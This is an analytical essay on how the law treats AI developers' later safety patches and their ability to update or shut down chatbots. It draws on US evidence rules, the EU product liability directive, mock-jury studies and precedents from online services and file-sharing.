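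In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida, the company announced new safety measures as the suit became public in October 2024, including a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention hotline. Because the family sued in federal court, they could not have used that message as proof of a defect, though the parents in *Raine* might be able to use similar evidence.

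In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. She accepted that the app could be a product to the extent that the alleged defects lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the company controlled what the chatbot said, or that its ability to change the chatbot would prove such control. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and the judge never had to decide at a trial whether the claimant could use that ability to prove control.

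### The European definition of control

Article 4(5) of the European directive defines control. A product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can supply software updates or upgrades, either itself or through someone else, even if it has never released one. A manufacturer also has control if it authorizes another company to add a component or modify the product.

The directive covers software as a product, including software that users reach over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. So a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers would find it very hard to deny control. It could still argue that the chatbot's advice isn't part of the product, because the directive excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. But according to the preamble, a manufacturer remains liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected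 behavior and that behavior causes harm, which makes it harder to blame a chatbot's answers on the user.

Control mainly takes defenses away from the manufacturer. It does not by itself make the manufacturer liable, because a claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, although courts can presume either point in some circumstances.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defense if the defect comes from software, a substantial modification, or a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, as long as the cause is within the manufacturer's control. If an update in June makes the drain chatbot start recommending chlorine gas, the developer can't avoid liability by showing that the version it launched in March was safe.

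Control also affects which date a court uses to judge the product. Article 7 requires courts to consider when the product left the manufacturer's control, not only when it went on sale. A hosted chatbot may not leave the developer's control until the developer withdraws it. The level of safety that people are entitled to expect could therefore rise while the developer keeps the chatbot running.

The directive is more favorable to developers on what a patch proves. Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better version, including an update, came later. Courts must consider recalls and other safety interventions, but according to the preamble, these should not in themselves create a presumption of a defect. An American court applying Rule 407 would exclude the drain filter as proof of a defect, whereas a European court could consider it but would need other evidence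 to find a defect.

A safety patch is also unlikely to create much new liability. The directive treats a "substantial modification" as putting the product on the market again, which starts a new ten-year period for claims. Unless other product safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee and changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. A filter that only blocks a poisonous recipe would not meet that test, but an update that gave the chatbot access to users' bank accounts might.

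### Whether a maker can escape by giving up updates

Because the directive defines control by the ability to update, a manufacturer might hope to avoid these rules by giving up that ability. The preamble leaves some room for this. It says that manufacturers should not be liable for missing security updates when supplying or installing them is beyond their control, and that the directive itself does not require them to supply updates.

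The table compares a manufacturer that can update its product with one that cannot and has not authorized anyone else to modify it.

| | Can supply updates | Cannot supply updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defect already present at release | No defense based on timing | No defense based on timing |
| Software defect that arises after release | No defense based on timing | Can use the defense |
| Lack of a necessary safety update | No defense based on timing | Can use the defense |
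| Period that counts in deciding whether anyone could have discovered the defect | Until control ends | Up to release |

Giving up updates would do little to protect the drain chatbot's manufacturer from liability. If the model would have recommended the mixture on the day of its release, it was already defective, and the manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness. Many of a language model's faults come from its training, so they exist before anyone uses it.

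The last row could matter more. A manufacturer can avoid liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Suppose a developer releases a model in March, researchers discover a new way to bypass its safeguards in June, and someone uses it to cause an injury in July. A developer that can still update the model has to answer for what was discoverable in June, but one that gave up control in March can argue that only the knowledge available at that time counts. Individual countries may restrict this defense, but where it is available, it gives the developer some reason to give up the ability to patch.

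A court could close that gap by deciding that the public expects a chatbot's maker to be able to correct dangerous answers. A chatbot that its maker could not correct would then be defective from the start, much as American courts could treat missing shutdown capacity as a design defect. The directive allows this reading because it requires courts to consider a product's design and technical features. But the manufacturer would point to the preamble's statement that the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates.

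Other laws can impose the missing duty. *Recital 31* of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, states that the act should contain the obligation to provide security updates, while the directive deals with compensation. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if a product lacks the logging capability the law requires, so it is riskier for developers to avoid creating records.

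A company that hosts its own chatbot can't realistically use this escape, because it can always change what runs on its servers. Leaving changes to business customers wouldn't work either if the company authorizes those changes, because they would remain within its control. A customer that substantially modifies the product outside the company's control becomes a manufacturer too.

A developer could reduce its liability more by publishing its model than by giving up updates, which could only restore some defenses. The directive doesn't apply at all to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If another company builds that software into a commercial product, that company can be liable for the software's defects, but the original developer is not. It is unclear whether a model with published weights and secret training data would qualify as open source.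 A business would lose the exemption if it charged for the model, and generally also if it collected personal data in return.

### What speed adds

A slow fix can still count as evidence of control. The steps in *Clausen* came three years after the accident, and the judge let the jury consider them. Under the European definition, a developer that can supply an update has control even if it waits a year to do so.

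A fast fix can still be more persuasive evidence of control than a slow one. Storage Tank could plausibly argue that replacing a ramp in 1992 showed little about who had controlled it in 1989. The drain developer could not argue this about its filter, because a company that could change the chatbot at six in the evening could almost certainly have changed it that morning. A fast fix is therefore stronger evidence of when the developer had the power to change its system, but no better evidence of how far that power extended.

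A rule that treated speed itself as proof of control would go much further. Suppose two developers run similar chatbots on their own servers with the same tools, but one removes a dangerous answer in eight hours and the other takes eight weeks. Only the first would automatically be found to have control, although both had the same power over their chatbots and the second left its users in danger for much longer.

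## Whether later fixes sway juries and whether firms respond

A developer has reason to worry about evidence of its patches only if juries that hear this evidence find against the developer more often or make it pay more. Even then, the evidence discourages developers from building shutdown capacity only if they know about the risk and change their behavior. Researchers have tested the effect on mock jurors, using cases about a staircase and a snowboard. The effect on companies is much harder to study, and the nearest evidence comes from doctors' apologies and investigations of data breaches.

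### The staircase and the snowboard

The main jury experiments appear in Chao and Santos (2019), *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*. More than 1,700 online mock jurors each watched a video of one version of a case and gave a verdict. The videos lasted fifteen to seventeen minutes, according to Chao's summary for the Civil Jury Project. In each one, a judge introduced the case, a lawyer for each side argued with the help of slides, and the judge explained the law. Jurors who found the defendant liable also set the damages and decided whether the injured person had been careless too (contributory negligence).

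In the staircase case, a woman fell down steep stairs in her apartment building and sued the landlord for negligence. Chao and Santos wrote five versions, each adding something to the one before. The second version added the landlord's argument that a safer staircase was not feasible. The third added evidence that the landlord later built a landing. In the fourth, the judge told jurors they could use this evidence for one purpose but not another, and in the fifth, the judge also explained that the rule encourages people to fix problems.

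In the snowboard case, a man who had an accident on the board sued the manufacturer for product liability. The manufacturer argued that its design was as safe as it could be while still letting customers choose their own bindings. The other three versions added a safer later design, the simple instruction and the instruction with its explanation.

| | Staircase | Snowboard |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of liability when jurors heard about the fix | Rose significantly | Rose significantly, but by less |
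| Effect of the simple instruction on liability | Lower, but not significantly | None apparent |
| Effect of the explained instruction on liability | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly |
| Damages when jurors heard about the fix | No significant change | Fell from $310,000 to $259,000 (p = .076) |
| Contributory negligence when jurors heard about the fix | No similar effect | Rose from 31% to 46% (p = .11) |
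| Damages after the deduction for contributory negligence | No similar effect | Fell significantly (p = .04) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the evidence had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below .05.

The experiments support the lawyers' assumption that evidence of a fix helps claimants win, but they don't show that jurors reasoned badly. In the staircase case, the landlord had said that safer stairs weren't feasible and then built them. A juror who held this against him was inferring that they had been feasible, which Rule 407 allows when the parties dispute feasibility. But the explained instruction reduced findings of liability in that case, so some jurors had probably also treated the landing as an admission of fault.

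The findings on jury instructions matter to any defendant that fails to keep a later fix out of evidence. In *Clausen*, the judge told jurors that the new steps were relevant only to control. Chao and Santos tested a similar simple instruction and found no significant effect in either case. An AI developer in this position would do better to ask the judge to explain the reason for the limit as well, although even in the staircase case the explanation did not remove all of the fix's effect on jurors.

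### When a fix lowers the award

The snowboard results suggest that evidence of a fix may not always cost the defendant money. A defendant should care about its chance of losing multiplied by the average amount it pays when it loses, which Chao, Robertson and Yokum call the case expected value in *The Case for Scientific Jury Experiments*. With evidence of a fix, claimants in the snowboard case won more often but received less, and Chao and Santos found no significant difference in expected value between the versions.

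The one-off defendant in the earlier repair calculation turned down a $1 million fix that would have saved it $2 million in future claims, because evidence of the fix would have added $5 million in expected liability. If that evidence also reduced the award by the same proportion as in the snowboard case, from $50 million to about $41.8 million, it would add only $0.9 million. The fix would then cost $1.9 million in all, less than the $2 million it would save, so the defendant would make it. If damages stayed the same, as they roughly did in the staircase case, the defendant would still turn the fix down.

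Chao thinks damages fell because redesigning a product makes a company look less blameworthy, and jurors award more when they see the defendant's conduct as more blameworthy. He and Santos suspect that this happens only when the fix makes the defendant "look like a good citizen", as quoted in Holland & Hart's *If It Ain't Broke, and You Fix It, Take Care*. Building a landing on dangerous stairs may not have impressed jurors. They could see a chatbot filter that took an afternoon to write as a prompt response or as the least the developer could do.

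A change in which jurors set damages could also explain some of the drop in the average award. Only jurors who found the manufacturer liable set damages, and the evidence of the redesign changed who those jurors were. Suppose that 40 jurors in every 100 found liability without the evidence and awarded $310,000 on average. If the evidence persuaded ten more, who had been undecided and awarded only $55,000 each, the average would fall to $259,000 even though nobody had become more sympathetic to the manufacturer. These liability figures are invented, and the ten extra jurors would have to award very little, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

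The statistical evidence for the fall in net damages is also weak. The fall appeared in only one of the two experiments, and net damages was the only one of the three damages measures with a p-value below .05. Testing several measures raises the chance that one will be significant by luck, and a p-value of .04 is too close to the threshold to allow much adjustment for this. The experiments found no significant difference in expected value, but they may have been too small to detect a change.

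Even so, the results give defense lawyers a reason to reconsider their usual advice. Chao suggests that a defendant who will almost certainly lose on liability may want to tell the jury about the fix, in the hope of a smaller award. For an AI developer in that position, a same-day patch would be useful evidence, so a rollback system that made the patch possible would have some value in court. A developer with a good chance of winning on liability would still want to keep evidence of the patch from the jury.

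### Hindsight

Before these experiments, little research dealt directly with later fixes. Chao and Santos found one older study of Rule 407 and many studies of hindsight in other settings. Most of them gave small groups a short written description of a case, and none examined how evidence of a later fix affected damages.

The older research nevertheless offers the usual explanation for why a fix sways jurors, which is hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how something turned out tend to think the outcome was always likely. They also overestimate how much they and others could have predicted. *Hindsight Bias and the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule* (Eberwine, 2005) describes a test of this bias on doctors who all read the same case materials. Researchers told one group nothing about the diagnosis and told each of four other groups that a different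 diagnosis was correct. Doctors told that one of the least likely diagnoses was correct rated it as more probable than the uninformed group did.

A 1996 study by Susan and Gary LaBine tested how knowing the outcome affects judgments of negligence, using cases about therapists whose patients might become violent. People who knew that harm had followed were more inclined to find the therapist negligent, even when the therapist had met professional standards. Eberwine also cites an estimate that knowing the outcome may change 18 to 27 percent of people's decisions on negligence when the task is unfamiliar. Temple Law School describes a similar experiment about whether a city should have had someone tending a bridge. Mock jurors who knew that an accident had happened gave significantly higher estimates of the risk.

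Most of this work on hindsight bias is about the effect of knowing that an accident happened, which every juror knows whether or not the defendant fixed anything. In the staircase and snowboard experiments, all the mock jurors knew that someone had been hurt, so the extra findings of liability came from hearing about the fix. Hindsight bias explains why a defendant starts at a disadvantage, but it only suggests why a fix would make that worse.

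Eberwine takes that further step with *Kenny v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1978). A man had dragged a young woman to a dark end of a train platform and raped her, and four days later the transit authority installed a fluorescent light there. The jury heard about the light but was told not to treat it as evidence of negligence. Eberwine thinks it probably still influenced jurors' view of what the authority should have known beforehand. She cites Fischhoff's finding that people struggle to disregard a right answer once they know it, even when warned. Her explanation is plausible, but she infers it from psychology, and nobody tested what those jurors were thinking.

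She also separates hindsight bias from learning. Someone who hears about an accident should raise their estimate of how dangerous the thing is now. Hindsight bias is raising their estimate of what the defendant could have known before the accident. In the drain case, a juror can correctly learn from the filter that such filters are easy to write, but would be mistaken to conclude that the developer must have known about the chlorine recipe before anyone complained.

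Hindsight bias may be less of a problem for the control inference than for the fault inference, because whether the developer could have changed the chatbot that morning doesn't depend on what the developer knew about drain cleaner. A juror might still conclude that the developer should have changed it because it could have, and a limiting instruction would have to prevent that.

### Control and AI before mock jurors

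The staircase and snowboard experiments did not test whether people treat a later fix as proof of control, because nobody doubted that the landlord controlled the stairs or that the manufacturer designed the board. The experiments also did not involve AI. Two 2026 papers examine how people assign responsibility for what AI systems do, but neither tests the effect of later fixes.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, had 199 Americans act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. Then they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.

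The mock jurors were also asked whether each party had caused the harm and whether it had an obligation and the capacity to prevent it. The researchers ranked a party that unintentionally contributed to the harm higher if it had either the obligation or the capacity, and higher still if it had both. In the second round, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as the lower-ranked one in 84 percent of 381 comparisons. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have produced 57.6 percent.

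The mock jurors tended to base responsibility on a combination of duty and ability. A company that could have prevented the harm but had no obligation to ranked the same as one that had the obligation but not the ability, so the ranking can't show whether a developer would look less responsible if it gave up its shutdown tools. The mock jurors also read short descriptions of who could have prevented what, whereas a real jury might have to infer this from a patch.

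Their explanations show how differently people think about control of an AI system. One participant assigned 65 percent of the fault for the deleted data to the AI and none to the company, reasoning that the company wasn't directly involved in the deletion. Another reasoned that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. A third raised the deployer's share of the fault in the weight-loss case from zero to 10 percent after wondering whether the company could have trained the AI to ask about existing health conditions. That participant was judging the company by a safeguard it lacked. The proposal to judge developers by the capacity they should have had would work the same way.

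More than a third of the participants who passed the attention checks in both cases blamed the AI at least once. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, participants who could no longer do so gave at least some of its share to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company. Part of this shift occurs because people who scale up everyone else's share give each party some of the AI's fault. But in 26 of 95 judgments, the user or victim gained more than scaling up would explain. So at least some jurors don't assume that a company is responsible for everything its AI does, and evidence of a patch could change their minds.

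*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests a smaller effect. The researchers asked people how far a human user, an AI system and its developer had each caused a harm. Although the developer had the weakest causal control of the three, participants judged it to be about as much of a cause as the user when the AI had little autonomy, and about as much as the AI when it had somewhat more. The researchers conclude that people assign significant causality to a human who seems to have even minimal control over the system. If so, jurors may hold a developer responsible before they hear about any patch, and the patch would add little. But seeing someone as a cause is different from finding them liable, and a real developer would have a lawyer arguing that it wasn't responsible.

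A simple experiment could test the control inference. Researchers could show mock jurors versions of the drain case in which the developer makes no change, adds the filter in eight hours, or adds it after eight weeks. Another version could mention a rollback system that nobody used. Jurors would decide who controlled the chatbot and who was liable. The researchers would repeat the experiment with a hardware store that runs the chatbot on a rented model, where control is in doubt. If the filter changed verdicts only in the hardware store's case, a developer that runs its own chatbot would have little to fear from the inference. Varying the speed would show whether a fast fix hurts the developer by suggesting control or helps it by suggesting care.

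### Maine and Rhode Island as a test

A company's response is harder to observe than a juror's, because a repair nobody made leaves few traces. *The Exploding Pinto*, an undated discussion of Rule 407, finds no data on whether admitting evidence of repairs deters people from making them, and neither does Carver.

Rule changes in Maine and Rhode Island could test whether the drafters were right to dismiss the fear of deterring repairs. By Fielding's dates, Maine admitted later repairs as proof of fault from February 1976 to July 1995, and Rhode Island began to do so in October 1987. If the drafters were wrong, repairs should have slowed in Maine after 1976 and recovered after 1995, and slowed in Rhode Island after 1987.

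A sound comparison would have to measure repairs directly rather than count lawsuits, because the change in the rule also affects whether people sue and what their cases are worth. Researchers would need to know when each hazard was discovered and how long the owner took to remove it. They would also need records that exist whether or not anyone sued, such as building permits and safety inspection reports.

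Landlords, shops and town governments are better subjects than car makers. A car maker sells the same model in Rhode Island and Massachusetts, and is unlikely to leave a gear box unrepaired everywhere because of one small state's rule. Landlords, shops and towns have their accidents and most of their lawsuits in one place, and they are less likely to end up in federal court, where the federal rule would apply. But they are also the defendants least likely to have heard of their state's rule, so researchers would want to check whether they or their insurers had.

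Building codes, insurance prices and other things also change over twenty years, so researchers could compare each state with a neighbor that kept its rule. Suppose the share of reported hazards that owners fixed within a month fell from 70 to 66 percent in Rhode Island after 1987, and rose from 68 to 70 percent in Massachusetts. Rhode Island's share fell four points while its neighbor's rose two, so the estimated effect of the rule change would be a fall of six points.

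An effect of that size would be hard to detect. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point change from about 70 percent, researchers would need records of roughly 2,600 hazards from each state, both before and after the rule change. Even then, a single local event, such as a new inspection program in Providence, could produce the same result. Maine is useful because it changed its rule twice, and an unrelated event is unlikely to have slowed repairs when courts began admitting the evidence and then sped them up when courts stopped.

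No amount of data would fix two problems with applying this comparison to AI developers. Maine and Rhode Island changed whether a repair could be used to prove fault, but most states already allowed repairs as proof of control, and Maine continued to do so after 1995. A difference in repair rates would therefore show how owners respond when repairs can be used to prove fault, not how they respond when repairs can be used to prove control. It would also concern repairs to known hazards, whereas developers have to decide whether to pay for shutdown capacity before they know of a hazard.

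### Doctors who apologize

Medical apology laws rest on reasoning similar to that of Rule 407, and far more states have changed them. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed laws that keep a doctor's apology out of a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped doctors would apologize more freely, and that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue and more likely to settle.

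Early studies of whether this worked had mixed results. The law firm BLG (2019) explains that these studies used public data that left out some claims, such as those that ended without a payment. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) obtained records directly from a large national malpractice insurer, covering eight years of claims against 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty.

For doctors who regularly performed surgery, apology laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or on the average payment. For other doctors, the laws increased the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. The researchers argue that an apology can alert patients to a mistake they would otherwise have missed. The law keeps the apology from the jury, but the patient can still look for other evidence. Surgical patients are more likely to know the risks already, so they learn less from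 an apology.

Rule 407 leaves the same gap, because a public announcement of a patch can alert people who might sue even if a court excludes the patch as evidence. The woman in the drain case knew what had hurt her before the developer did anything, so the filter gave her no new reason to sue. But someone who had followed a chatbot's subtly wrong advice about medication and blamed the illness for the results might first learn that there was anyone to sue when the developer announced that it had corrected the advice on that drug. A developer worried about this would have a reason to patch quietly, which is easy with a hosted model, but no particular reason to leave the fault in place.

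The study measures claims and payments, not how many more doctors apologized after the laws passed or whether anyone practiced more safely. It shows that excluding evidence can fail to reduce a defendant's legal exposure, which is a reason to doubt that broader exclusion would reassure AI developers much. It can't show whether reassured developers would behave differently. It also covers only one medical specialty, and doctors who apologize often have a continuing relationship with the patient who was harmed.

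### Lawyers in charge of data breaches

The best evidence that companies change their conduct for fear of litigation comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They studied how the wish to keep information out of court affects what happens after a breach.

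When a company discovers an intruder in its computers, it often calls a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 percent of its investigations in 2020. Attorney-client privilege, which a technical firm can't offer on its own, covers lawyers' communications with consultants they hire to help them give legal advice. A related rule protects documents that anyone prepares because they expect a lawsuit. But courts don't apply these protections automatically. They consider factors such as who hired and supervised the investigators, who paid them, what their report contains and who received it.

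Lawyers therefore shape the investigation to look like legal work. According to the interviews, they often tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defenses. They restrict direct conversations between investigators and the client, and limit which employees may see the findings. Some insist on hiring a firm that doesn't know the client's network well. Lawyers routinely refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing, and increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report. One investigator recalled working under a company lawyer who specialized in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards.

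Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these habits can make it harder for companies to learn from a breach and prevent the next one. The missing recommendations are especially relevant to shutdown capacity. If a company ignores a written recommendation, the next claimant can use it as strong evidence against the company, so a cautious lawyer would rather not have one. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be an engineer reporting after an incident that the rollback took six hours and that another $500,000 would cut that to one. If nobody writes that report, the managers who set next year's budget may never learn that a faster system was possible.

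*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examines how insurers and lawyers influence the response to security incidents. It draws on 69 expert interviews, data on commercial relationships and an online workshop held to check the findings. Three of its four authors also worked on the earlier study, so it adds detail and a further check but isn't independent confirmation.

Interviews can reveal practices that companies would never announce, but they can't establish how common those practices are. These studies also don't compare breached companies that feared a lawsuit with similar ones that didn't, or count how many suffered a second breach. Some interviewees may have had a grievance, since investigators lose work and influence when lawyers take over. Companies may also have motives other than fear of lawsuits, such as avoiding bad publicity and regulators. Schwarcz and colleagues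 mention the more cynical possibility that emphasizing confidentiality helps lawyers keep control of a profitable business. In a 2020 case over a breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court dismissed concerns that the rules on confidentiality undermine security.

The interviews support the worry about missing records much more than the worry about missing tools. The companies still hired investigators and responded to the attacks, but they gave up the paperwork, which seemed least necessary at the time and mattered most to a future claimant. Schwarcz and colleagues would protect incident-response material whether or not a lawyer was involved, and would restrict evidence of later remedial measures. In return, companies would have to disclose specific technical evidence about the breach. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer write down why its rollback was slow, while still giving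 injured people the facts about what the model did.

But a company under attack has strong reasons apart from litigation to stop the intruder. Schwarcz and colleagues cite insurance data indicating that the disruption from a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, costs more than the litigation. When an AI developer's chatbot gives a stranger dangerous advice, however, the stranger suffers most of the harm. The developer may lose customers and its reputation, but the service keeps running. Fear of litigation could therefore influence a developer's decision to pay for shutdown tools more than it influences a breached company's decision to respond to an attack.

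## Whether other industries have given up control to avoid liability

Companies in several other industries have had to choose whether to keep a way to intervene, which could make them liable for what their users did. Online services faced this choice in the 1990s, file-sharing companies after 2000, and cryptocurrency developers more recently. The most direct published advice comes from a lawyer who represented one of the file-sharing companies and told developers not to build remote kill switches or automatic updates.

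These cases are only analogies for AI. In most of them, users caused the harm on purpose, by libeling someone or copying music, but the user in the drain case was the victim.

### Prodigy's delete function

In 1991 a federal court in New York considered whether CompuServe, an early online service, was liable for allegedly defamatory statements in a newsletter about broadcast journalism. CompuServe carried the newsletter in one of its more than 150 forums. According to the opinion in *Cubby Inc. v. CompuServe*, an independent company had contracted to "manage, review, create, delete, edit and otherwise control the contents" of that forum.

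American law treats publishers more strictly than booksellers, who are generally liable for a libel only if they knew or had reason to know about it. Judge Leisure treated CompuServe like a bookseller and ruled for it without a trial. In extracts printed in Phrack's *The CompuServe Case* (1992), he wrote that CompuServe had no more editorial control over a newsletter on its service than a library or newsstand would, and could not feasibly check everything it carried.

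Its competitor Prodigy lost a similar argument four years later. The brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont sued after a message on Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board accused it of criminal fraud. Prodigy had promoted itself as a family-oriented service and compared itself to a newspaper. It had content guidelines and software that screened every message for offensive language. Its "Board Leaders" enforced the guidelines and could use an "emergency delete function" to remove a message and send its author a prepared explanation. Stratton Oakmont offered this function as part of its evidence that Prodigy was a publisher.

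In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, which is a trial court, agreed with Stratton Oakmont. He wrote that Prodigy had made a "conscious choice" to gain the benefits of editorial control, and that this exposed it to more liability than CompuServe. Prodigy's delete function was a kind of shutdown capacity, and the court counted it against the company that built it.

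But Ain did not treat the ability to intervene as enough for liability. He approved of an earlier ruling in favor of local television stations that had broadcast a disputed report from *60 Minutes*. The stations had a contractual right to block the program, three hours to review it and the technical means to stop it. They had censored other network programs, but they were not liable because they had not exercised editorial control over that broadcast. Prodigy lost because it regularly used its tools and advertised that it did. By analogy, an AI developer that often adds same-day filters would be at greater risk of liability under Ain's reasoning than one that has never used its rollback system outside testing.

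Ain also considered the objection that his ruling would drive every network to abandon control of its bulletin boards. He thought this wrongly assumed that customers wouldn't pay for a supervised service. An extra dollar a month from each of Prodigy's two million subscribers would have brought in $24 million a year, which could have covered substantial legal costs. His argument holds only if customers value the control. Prodigy's subscribers may well have wanted a family-friendly service, but few people would choose a chatbot because its developer can revoke the credentials of a thousand agents at once.

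Neither case shows that a service gave up control because of liability. CompuServe's use of an outside company helped it in court, but a service with 150 specialist forums had other good reasons to let specialists run them. Prodigy told the court that it had stopped reviewing messages by hand long before the ones about Stratton Oakmont appeared, and that manually reviewing 60,000 messages a day wasn't feasible, which is an explanation based on cost rather than liability. Other services had little time to respond to the Prodigy ruling, because Congress changed the law less than nine months later.

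### How Congress answered Prodigy

The Digital Media Law Project's *Immunity for Online Publishers Under the Communications Decency Act* describes the two decisions as background to Section 230, which Congress passed in February 1996. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A separate provision protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. One of the statute's stated aims is to remove disincentives to develop blocking and filtering tools, so Congress was worried enough about services giving up control to legislate on it.

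Under Section 230, Prodigy's delete function would no longer have made it a publisher. In the earlier model's terms, Congress made the chance of liability very low with or without the tool. This resembles excluding evidence of shutdown capacity, and has the same drawback for injured people. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the immunity applied even when a service knew about a defamatory message and was slow to remove it. A service could therefore build a delete function without legal risk, but it could also leave the function unused.

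AI developers can't count on the same protection, because Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides. When a chatbot recommends mixing two drain cleaners, it generates that advice itself, even if it learned about the ingredients from other people's writing.

### After Napster

Napster let people copy music from each other's computers. The songs never passed through its servers, but those servers held a central index of who had which song. Eighteen record companies sued in December 1999. By February 2001, analysts estimated that Napster's users were exchanging nearly three billion songs a month.

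The record companies relied partly on vicarious liability, which in copyright law applies to anyone who has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and benefits financially from the infringement, even without knowing about it. In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit found that Napster probably met this test. Its power to block users counted as control, and it had to use that power "to its fullest extent".

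Napster then added filters that identified songs by name and, later, by sound. The filters missed some songs, and the trial judge ordered the service to stay closed until it could block every song the record companies had reported. Napster went bankrupt before a trial. Its control over the service had therefore exposed it to court orders as well as damages. AI developers could face similar orders. The parents in *Raine* asked the court to make OpenAI end certain conversations automatically.

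*Peer-to-Peer File Sharing and Copyright Law* (von Lohmann, 2003) gave developers twelve pieces of advice on reducing their legal risk. Von Lohmann, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, told them to sell finished software instead of a continuing service and to give up any control over their users, with "no remote kill switch, automatic updates feature, contractual termination rights, or other similar mechanisms".

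He objected to automatic updates because copyright owners had begun to use them as evidence of control. They argued that a company that could change software on its customers' computers could add a filter that recognized copyrighted songs. This argument applies the control inference to patching. He also warned against software that reported how people used it, since the reports could show that the company knew about infringement. He advised against answering customers' questions too, because a message from a user who couldn't get *The Matrix* to download properly would be evidence.

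Most of this list would easily apply to AI. A developer that followed it would have no way to disable its model, no record of what the model had done and no way for the husband in the drain case to complain.

But von Lohmann also said developers could do the opposite and build a system that let them monitor users thoroughly and block infringers, as long as they used it. The dangerous position was in between, where a company had enough control to be responsible for the infringement but not enough to stop it. His updated guide (von Lohmann 2006) no longer recommended monitoring as a way to avoid vicarious liability, only a design that made control over users impossible. It still advised against kill switches and automatic updates.

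### Whether liability drove the change

File-sharing software became much harder to control after Napster. Grokster and StreamCast, two of the companies that followed it, had no central index. Their users' computers searched one another for files, so the companies couldn't remove a song from a list or see who was copying it.

*When Code Isn't Law*, by Wu (2003), compares the designers of file-sharing programs to tax lawyers, who look for gaps between a law's stated goals and its practical limits. Copyright owners had always relied on suing a small number of large intermediaries, such as record manufacturers, and had almost never sued people for copying at home. File-sharing designers made mass distribution look like home copying, with no intermediary to sue.

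The order of events only roughly fits a legal motive. *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, a set of course materials, describes programmers quickly developing decentralized programs after the injunction against Napster. But Gnutella, the system StreamCast later used, came out in March 2000, three months after the record companies sued Napster and four months before the first injunction. At that point, no court had decided that a central index was a legal problem.

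Decentralized networks also had practical advantages, several of which the Supreme Court listed in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005). The company doesn't have to pay for a central server, popular files can arrive faster because many people have copies, and no single fault can bring down the whole network. Universities, libraries and government agencies used such networks too.

Customers had their own reason to want a network that nobody could close. StreamCast planned to attract Napster's users if a court shut Napster down, and in one proposed advertisement it asked where those users had gone "when the lights went off". This reason depends on the law, but it has little to do with StreamCast's own liability for damages. It also hardly applies to chatbots. People who copied music illegally benefited from the lack of control, but most people who ask a chatbot about a blocked drain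 would want its developer to be able to correct it.

Von Lohmann's advice is unusually good evidence that fear of liability influenced the design of file-sharing software. He wrote for developers, named the tools they should leave out and gave the legal reason. He also represented StreamCast in the *Grokster* litigation. His advice doesn't establish which features any company removed because of it, and he gave security as an additional reason to let users refuse updates.

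The potential damages were also far greater than in a typical dispute over one chatbot answer. A copyright owner can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 for willful infringement. For 10,000 songs, that comes to between $7.5 million and $300 million, or as much as $1.5 billion if the infringement was willful. A company facing such sums has much more reason to redesign its product than an AI developer worried that a patch will slightly improve a claimant's case.

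### *Grokster* and the missing filters

The new design worked in court at first. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit decided that Grokster and StreamCast were not liable for what people did with the current versions of their software. It also rejected the argument about updates that had worried von Lohmann, holding that the possibility of upgrading software on someone else's computer was irrelevant to vicarious liability. At least one appeals court has therefore refused to treat the ability to patch a product as control over how customers use it.

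The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2005, but on a different ground. It held that a company that distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. The companies had courted former Napster users and helped people play copyrighted files. Their advertising revenue grew as people used the software more, and most of that use was illegal.

The Court also counted the companies' failure to develop filters as evidence of their intent. StreamCast had rejected another company's offer to help monitor infringement and blocked the internet addresses of organizations it thought were monitoring its network. A company could thus make its legal position worse by avoiding control. But the Court added in a footnote that, without other evidence of intent, a court could not hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product also had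 substantial lawful uses.

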